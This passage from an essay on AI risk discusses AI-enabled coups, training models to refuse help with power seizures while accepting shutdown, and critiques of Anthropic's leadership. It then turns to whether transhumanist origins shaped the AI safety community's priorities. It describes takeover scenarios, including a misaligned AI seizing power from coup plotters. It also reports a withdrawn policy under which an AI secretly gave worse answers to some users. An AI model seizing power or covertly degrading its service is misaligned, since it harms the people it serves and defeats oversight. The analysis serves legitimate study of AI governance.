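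Pueyo had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from the way companies grow, though with less detail about how the machines would come to trade among themselves. The story depends on regulators failing for years and on robots able to run whole industries, which don't yet exist. Critch and Russell thought regulators could do better, and gave the example of lead in food. Nobody can taste the lead in one meal, but small amounts damage people's minds over time, so an agency has to test for it on everyone's behalf.

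The classification is less useful for coups, because it is mainly about the people who create an AI. For example, it is hard to classify a general who uses models bought from an honest company to take over a country.

### When obedience is dangerous

Teaching an AI to obey its owner reduces the risk that the AI itself will take over, but it increases the danger from an owner who wants to rule the country. How far builders should train an AI to refuse orders therefore depends partly on how much they trust the people who will give those orders.

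In the earlier example, the builders had a 90% chance of controlling their AI and a 50% chance of bad intentions, which here means wanting to seize power. If they train the AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, and it refuses four times out of five, the chance of a human takeover falls from 45% to 9%. The total risk, including a 10% chance of losing control, falls from 55% to 19%.

This training has a drawback if an AI that sometimes disobeys is harder to control. With these invented figures, the training is still worthwhile if the chance of controlling the AI stays above 50%. If only one builder in twenty wants power, the total risk before training is 14.5%, and the training is worthwhile only if the chance of control stays above about 86%. So people who trust AI's owners should accept much less disobedience than people who don't.

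An AI can only refuse to help with a coup if it recognises one. For example, a president might order the army to put down an armed rebellion, while the rebels say the president stole the election. If most of the army were AIs, their decision to obey or refuse might determine who governs. Copies of one model would probably all decide the same way, so a million of them would be much less of a check than a million soldiers.

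Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a partial answer in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers "rather than blindly following orders". A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to check for legitimate authority. The off switch is safer because it leaves the decision with people and gives more of them a veto. It works only while the courts are independent, and a would-be dictator would try to end that independence first.

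Anthropic chose a different compromise for its Claude models. In the "constitution" it published in January 2026, the company instructs them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, but not to resist if the company wants to correct them or shut them down. A model that only refuses can't easily take over by itself. But an owner who can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so outsiders need to know what the owner is doing.

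The two dangers also overlap. People plotting a coup in secret would have to trust AI with weapons and security while few people were watching it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters might end up helping it seize power instead.

### What laboratories and funders did

Amodei's essays are the most detailed treatment of the subject by the head of a leading AI company. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that people should probably worry substantially more about AI being used to take or hold power than about small groups using it for destruction. He ranked the possible culprits from most to least serious: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for him to name AI companies.

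His main fear about weapons, much like Davidson's, was that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, even for democracies. He also suggested that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda.

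Amodei also took up the economic argument. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of America's annual output, which would be $600 billion today. Amodei pointed out that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, and he expected AI to produce fortunes in the trillions. He feared that the very rich would control government policy once the economy no longer needed most people, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He favoured higher taxes, and said that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

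Amodei's first defence, however, was to keep advanced chips from China and give democracies' armies and intelligence services strong AI. This may prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world, but Davidson and his co-authors feared that elected governments might misuse the same tools. Amodei acknowledged the tension and wanted legal limits on those governments.

The concern has had less effect on the rules Amodei proposed for AI companies. In June he called for compulsory tests of the most advanced models and government power to block unsafe ones, but limited both to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He dealt with seizures of power separately, through limits on weapons and surveillance and better company governance. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Its opening list of risks included loss of control,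 cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not political power. It is possible to test whether a model would help with a coup, but officials have far more practice testing for hacking.

Some funders took an interest before he did. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce the concentration of power through AI. Its entire first round of AI safety grants, in 2015, had totaled about $7 million. Forethought, where Davidson works, researches coups, among other subjects. It also employs William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, so much of the new work came from people close to the old community. But one of Kulveit's co-authors was a researcher at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious science.

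### Warnings from those who hold the power

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". An obvious objection to his position is that his own company was one of them and kept growing.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition. He argued that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests could not be reconciled, though he did not accuse Amodei of lying. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Karpf rejected a comparison between bank regulators and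 METR, an independent organisation that was to monitor Anthropic. Banks listen to regulators because regulators can punish them, and METR has no such power.

Others objected to how Anthropic used the power it already had. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity, described a policy that let Anthropic secretly make its AI's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thought the company's real mistake was to assume "the decision was theirs to make".

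A third group suspected that the warnings were a way to gain power. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers. An expensive process can shut out smaller companies even if nobody intends it to. If a test costs $20 million, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and 20% for one that brings in $100 million.

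Amodei answered this charge in August, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He argued that AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because the strongest models need so much computing power. He said that letting everyone download models would help somewhat, but would mostly shift power to whoever owned the most chips. He also noted that SB 53, a Californian law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and said he wanted the strictest tests for the most advanced models. He argued that rules like these slow the leaders and help smaller companies catch up.

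The exemptions address the Examiner's objection well, at least in laws that contain them, but not Karpf's or Konwinski's, because helping a competitor grow gives the public no say in what Anthropic does with its own models. For that problem, Amodei pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, and proposed giving government the power to block dangerous models. But the trust is part of the company's own design, and the blocking power would not cover a model that passed all four tests but was loyal to the wrong person.

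## Did the origins cause the priorities?

Several critics say the early safety community neglected present-day harms and the people who might own a superintelligence because its founders were transhumanists. But people with no transhumanist hopes might have made the same choices, so the critics need to show that transhumanism explains those choices better than other causes do.

### The TESCREAL thesis

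The best-known argument that the origins caused the priorities comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Torres coined TESCREAL from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI to transform the world, cosmists hope to spread new kinds of mind through space, and rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres argued that the seven grew out of one another and are best seen as a single movement.

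Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on writings by people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), reporting on the money and connections behind AI organisations, and histories of eugenics. They found that the seven ideologies share ancestors and members, expect either paradise or doom, contain much the same prejudices, and have very rich supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

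Transhumanism has roots in eugenics, which may help to explain why some people admire intelligence so much. But eugenics is a poor explanation of why they feared a misaligned machine more than a dictator with an obedient one. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks included the possibility that clever people would have too few children, but he doubted that this would matter, and the early safety community did not work on it.

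Better evidence for Torres is the answer Yudkowsky gave when someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He wanted enough survivors to form a viable population with a food supply, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He was applying Bostrom's distinction between disasters humanity can and can't recover from. Someone who cared only about people alive now might also risk a terrible war to prevent certain extinction, but would have no reason to bring up the chance of reaching the stars.

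Gebru and Torres also think that talk of safety protects AI companies, because a company can present itself as humanity's guardian while its products hurt people. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using such language "to evade accountability". Gebru and Torres add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because testers need to know what it is for. That is a serious objection to building AGI, but it doesn't depend on the movement's transhumanist origins.

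The essay *Against TESCREALISM* calls the whole approach guilt by association, since a critic can discredit any idea by grouping it with bad ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Huxley's eugenics makes fear of AI unreasonable, but a weaker one to a claim about history. The grouping is not arbitrary, because some of the same people wrote for the extropian list, founded the Singularity Institute and started LessWrong.

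Torres's definition is a bigger problem. It counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", but Torres also describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as varieties of transhumanism. Every extropian therefore qualifies automatically, and the overlap is partly a result of how Torres divided up the labels. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanists who suspected that some of them took themselves too seriously, asked Torres whether many people really accept all seven.

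In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everyone who accepts one of these ideas accepts all of them, since many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

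Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will work on AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate, whatever either thinks of future generations. This is largely right, but the transhumanists' background could still have shaped their priorities through what they expected to happen, even if their values made little difference. In 2000, they were among the few people who believed superhuman AI might arrive within decades.

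### Safety as an inoculation

Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism* that transhumanists adopted the language of safety to make their programme respectable. Gleiberman borrows the critic Roland Barthes's idea of "inoculation", in which admitting a few of a project's faults protects it from deeper criticism. The main document is a 2002 strategy in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to leave behind their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. On this view, effective altruism later carried the same programme into charities and governments under the name of longtermism.

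Much of the later programme resembles the earlier one. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, the Singularity Institute was telling donors that a small gift would do more good there than almost anywhere else. The hope also clearly persisted after the language changed. Gleiberman quotes Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

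The dates fit less well, since Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, before Hughes gave this advice. The institute then ignored the most important part of the advice, and when Hibbard proposed regulation in 2003, Yudkowsky opposed him. Warning that a machine might kill everyone also did not make a tiny charity respectable in 2003. If Yudkowsky had only wanted to advertise AI, he would have had no reason to stop his own project until he knew how to make it safe.

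Gleiberman is more convincing about effects than about motives. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly in the hope of making AI safer, and five years later ChatGPT set off a race between companies. Gleiberman compares this to the "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles. The people who warned of the gap may have been sincere, but their warnings encouraged the United States to build more missiles.

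Gleiberman also cites the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who received a $1,145,000 safety grant from Open Philanthropy with a colleague in 2018 and helped found Covariant, whose robots pick goods in warehouses. This example is weaker evidence because the grant can't have led Abbeel and his partners to found the company. Gleiberman dates it to 2020, but they had started it under another name in 2017. The example does show how hard it is to fund AI safety without also helping people who build AI.

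### Was there one transhumanism?

Any claim that transhumanism caused the community's priorities needs to specify which kind of transhumanism. Taillandier found several partly conflicting ideas of how the posthuman future would arrive. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of that future, including the wish to preserve intelligence and civilisation from existential risk. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls the movement "distinctly schismatic" and says that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict some of More's central beliefs.

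*Cosmos-Politanism*, by Bell and Taillandier, starts its history in the 1920s, when the leading British transhumanists were socialists. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wanted to control human evolution, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, expected people to replace most of their bodies with machinery. Both men thought capitalism and nationalism stood in the way of such changes. Bernal also imagined that scientists might keep the rest of humanity in a zoo so well run that nobody inside noticed. People could therefore hope to become posthuman and still care about who would hold power.

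Bell and Taillandier also find that most transhumanists, whatever their politics, expected to improve the world mainly by changing human nature and only secondarily by designing better institutions. Most also gave scientists or entrepreneurs a leading role in deciding where humanity should go.

These beliefs explain the early community's choices better than eugenics does. Someone who thinks politics goes wrong because human minds are limited will naturally try to build a better mind. Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would prevent war and misuse, so he concentrated on designing it. He thought a small, competent group could do this for everyone, and he distrusted voters and legislators who wanted to interfere.

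Bostrom shared some of this but trusted governments more. In 2002 he wrote that preventing extinction could justify violating a nation's sovereignty, and he wanted states to cooperate against dangerous technologies. He also considered a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level that might be a world government or an AI. Bell and Taillandier note that Ben Goertzel, another transhumanist, criticised such ideas in 2015 as "AI vanguardism". The preference for minds over institutions was common among transhumanists but not universal.

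### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than the extropians. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, who said we should eventually "expect the machines to take control". He thought that once machines could think, they would soon leave our "feeble powers" behind, partly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

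Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to the modern idea of misalignment in 1960, when he warned in *Science* that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we gave it the purpose we really wanted. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories that grants a wish exactly as worded. Arthur Samuel, who had written a draughts program that learned from play, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what its programmers tell it to do. Samuel's claim is compatible with Wiener's warning, which was that people often give machines the wrong instructions.

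I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He also wrote that human survival depended on building one soon. By the late 1990s, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that the word "survival" should have been "extinction". Yudkowsky changed his mind in the same direction soon afterward.

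Anyone who expected machines to become much cleverer than people, and thought about it for long enough, might have noticed that the machines' goals would matter, whether or not they were an extropian. That is a good reason to think misalignment would have been on any such person's list of risks.

But Wiener also worried about who would control machines and whose jobs they would take. In 1947 he publicly refused to share his research on guided missiles because he didn't want the military to use it. Two years later he wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, to warn him that automatic factories would put people out of work. He raised both concerns more than a decade before his 1960 warning about machines' purposes. The argument for misalignment can explain why the early community took up that problem, but not why it did so little about the others.

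### What was there to misuse?

The early community could fairly cite the weakness of AI in 2000 as a reason for paying little attention to scams or surveillance by AI, although CPSR had shown that even crude systems could do harm. But that weakness is a poor reason for putting misalignment ahead of misuse, because no superintelligence existed to be misaligned either. Transhumanists also worried about malicious uses of other immature technologies. Bostrom, for example, put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list when nobody could build the weapons he had in mind.

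Hardly anyone outside the community was thinking about how a company or a president might use a superintelligence to take over a country. This weakens another defence of the community, that it left other dangers to people who already worked on them. If its members had only been looking for important problems that nobody else was working on, they should have been as interested in this kind of takeover as in the AI's goals. Hibbard even raised the danger on their mailing list in 2003.

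The forecast of a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence explains their lack of interest better than either defence. Someone without transhumanist hopes could have made this judgement about technology, but the people who did had spent years discussing nanotechnology and the Singularity with other transhumanists, so the forecast isn't entirely separate from their transhumanist origins as an explanation.

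### Did the donors decide?

Donors might have steered the community towards dangers that did not threaten their businesses. If so, the money should have come before the priorities.

| When | Money | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Small gifts to the Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky was coming to fear superintelligence |
| December 2005 | Thiel matches gifts to the institute up to $100,000 | The institute had put misalignment first for at least two years |
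| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school gives Bostrom's institute £1.3 million | Bostrom had published his argument about existential risk in 2002 |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute awards about $7 million, from Musk and Open Philanthropy | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for a year |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million | OpenAI researchers had helped write *Concrete Problems* |
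| 2015–2023 | Open Philanthropy's work brings total spending on AI safety above $300 million | Most of the main technical problems had names by 2016 |

The last figure comes from Bell and Taillandier, who credit the spending to philanthropists influenced by Bostrom's work. The spending averages more than $35 million a year, several hundred times as much as Thiel offered to match in 2005. Large donors clearly made the field bigger, but they arrived too late to have chosen its first problem. The exception is Brian Atkins, the institute's first backer. But Yudkowsky's concern for him in 2000 was a reason for caution, which is not the kind of influence that critics of the donors have in mind.

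Donors can also change a field by choosing whom to support, because the priorities of the groups they fund can come to look like the whole field's within a few years. In *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes recalls that when Thiel's money began to reach the World Transhumanist Association, members started talking about "seasteading", or founding new communities at sea beyond government control. Tom Bell had already proposed something similar in *Extropy* in 1991, so the money didn't create the idea, but it may have made it more popular in an association whose founders had wanted to get away from libertarianism.

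Nobody knows which early AI groups failed because no donor liked them. Hibbard's case can't answer this, because he never had an institute to fund. If a foundation had offered $100,000 in 2003 for work on the politics of superintelligence, it might have found someone to do it.

### A few people's tastes

The early community was so small that its priorities may simply have been those of its founders. Yudkowsky liked mathematics, and only the mathematical part of the problem seemed impossible to him. He had no experience of government and didn't want any. A lawyer with the same hopes for the future might have founded an institute that spent its first years on treaties.

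Oxford provides a rough test. Bostrom and Sandberg also came from the extropian list, but their institute worked on human enhancement, studied many kinds of existential risk and did not focus mainly on AI until around 2010. It later housed Allan Dafoe's centre for AI governance. Two institutes with much the same origins therefore chose different subjects under different directors. The test is rough because the Oxford institute also had different funders and had to satisfy a university.

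The founders' tastes are also hard to separate from their origins. A movement that admires intelligence and distrusts politicians is especially likely to attract people like Yudkowsky. Most respondents to the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey, which Cremer and Kemp cited, were fairly young men. A group of young men with technical interests might prefer technical problems even if they had never heard of uploading. But the survey covered a different organisation, several years after the Singularity Institute had chosen its priorities, so it can't show how much the makeup of the group influenced that choice.

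### People from the same list

Transhumanism did not determine people's priorities, since people with transhumanist roots do not all have the same fears, and some people with other roots share them.

| Person | Background | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropian list | Misaligned superintelligence |
| Max More | Founder of extropianism | Deaths from ageing if AI comes too late |
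| Ray Kurzweil | Co-founder of the Singularity Summit | Engineered viruses, then nanotechnology, then AI |
| Ben Goertzel | Extropian and AI developer | AI in the hands of a small elite |
| James Hughes | World Transhumanist Association | Unsafe technology and unequal access |
| Marc Andreessen | Investor who called himself a "TESCREAList" | Delay and regulation |
| Stuart Russell | Academic AI research | Misaligned superintelligence |
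| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks | Loss of control, along with misuse |

Goertzel had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, but in 2010 he published a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it friendly would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel complained that nobody at the institute had set out a rigorous argument for this. He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but pointed out that engineers don't pick minds at random.

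Goertzel's reply works against a careless version of the argument, in which engineers pick a mind at random from all possible minds. A baker doesn't pick a loaf at random from all possible arrangements of flour and water, and most loaves are edible. But Yudkowsky expected engineers to aim for a good mind and miss, and he thought a near miss could be fatal. The two men disagreed about how accurately engineers could aim, which has little to do with whether either of them wanted to live forever.

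Kurzweil also took the dangers seriously. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he treated engineered viruses as the more immediate threat. He admitted that nothing could fully protect against a hostile superintelligence, but hoped that AI developed in an open society with free markets would reflect that society's values.

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the extropian list debated AI online: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and transhumanist who was also a leading member of the list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate. Its writer claims membership of the "hardline pro-AI camp", which may have affected the account.

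Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers can't see how their models work. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, and he would count humanity's survival as a success even if the treaty led to a conventional war. Max More answered that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI could help. Others preferred several imperfect layers of protection to the perfect one Yudkowsky demanded, and suggested defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI.

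Vita-More remarked that they were all good people who had known each other for decades. "We're not aligned," she added.

More and Yudkowsky may not need different values to disagree this much. Someone who cares only about people now alive should accept roughly a year's delay for each percentage point it takes off the risk of extinction. To use invented figures, More should oppose a twenty-year pause if he thinks it would reduce the risk by two points, while Yudkowsky should support it if he thinks it would reduce the risk by fifty.

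*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* doubts that transhumanists can study danger impartially, since finding more danger than benefit would seem to contradict their ideology. Max More fits this description fairly well, but Yudkowsky doesn't, because he concluded that the technology he had most wanted to build would kill everyone.

The debate does show some common ground. In Mindplex's account, the speakers discussed extinction, ageing, rogue countries and whether AI is conscious, but not discrimination or the possibility of a president or company using AI to rule. The writer may have left something out, but this is roughly what we would expect if the old list had influenced which questions its members found interesting while leaving them free to answer differently.

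### People who came from elsewhere

Before Yudkowsky first wrote to the extropian list, Russell had already begun to ask what would happen if AI succeeded. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in 1995, ended with a section on that question. He later read the early community's work, and the 2009 edition discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, so his concern wasn't wholly independent. But he also came to it on his own, through the theory of machines that pursue objectives.

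Hinton and Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern neural networks, changed their minds about AI risk much later. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they were its first two listed signatories. Bengio has said that he had met the arguments years before but took them seriously only after ChatGPT. The early community may have supplied the arguments, but the performance of real systems persuaded him.

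These cases show that transhumanism was neither necessary nor sufficient for a fear of misalignment, but it could still have been a cause. Most smokers never get lung cancer and some people who get it never smoked, but smoking makes the disease much more likely. Suppose five of 500 people on the extropian list worked on misalignment in 2003, compared with one of 100,000 computer scientists elsewhere. The rate on the list would be a thousand times higher, even though 99% of its subscribers did something else.

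Those figures are invented, and even real ones wouldn't prove that the list produced the fear. People joined the list because they already cared about the subjects discussed there. When Yudkowsky announced his web pages on it in November 1996, one of them was already about the Singularity. Through the list he found opponents, including Bostrom, and later colleagues and money. Without it, he might have had the same ideas but no institute.

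The dates suggest a more modest effect. Transhumanists began to organise around the risk of misalignment soon after 2000, while most of the well-known machine learning researchers who came to share their concern did so between 2014 and 2023. Transhumanist origins may have determined who took superintelligence seriously when there was little evidence for it, but had less influence on what people feared once they took it seriously.

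### Two changes at the same time

The community's later history seems to support the critics. Misalignment came first while transhumanists dominated the community, and misuse and the concentration of power moved up when machine learning researchers and policy specialists joined. But AI was also becoming far more capable in those years, so either the new members or the new capabilities could have changed the priorities.

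| | When AI was weak | When AI was capable |
|---|---|---|
| **People from the early community** | The Singularity Institute worked on misalignment | Yudkowsky still puts misalignment first, while Andrew Critch, once at MIRI, also studies misuse and harms that nobody intends |
| **People from elsewhere** | CPSR worked on war, privacy and unreliable computers | Hinton and Bengio warn of both misalignment and misuse |

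Both the people and the technology differ between the Singularity Institute in 2003 and Hinton in 2023, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The other two cases help a little. CPSR's members were working with weak computers and chose different dangers, which suggests that background mattered. But they didn't expect superintelligence, and might have agreed with Yudkowsky if they had. Critch's subjects broadened while his background stayed the same, which suggests that something besides origins affected his priorities. But by then he was writing with Russell, so the change may have come from a new colleague rather than from new technology.

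The TESCREAL thesis has a similar difficulty. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and says it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. Neural networks began to make a great deal of money in those same years. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the ideology "no less integral" to the race for AGI. To establish that, we would have to know what the companies would have built if their founders had wanted only to get rich. Such founders would surely have wanted a machine that could do most people's jobs.

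A better test would compare people who entered the field in the same year and saw the same systems. If the former transhumanists among them put misalignment further ahead of misuse than their colleagues did, advances in AI could not explain the difference. But people already inclined to worry about superintelligence might have been more likely to become transhumanists, so researchers would also need to ask what they had feared beforehand.
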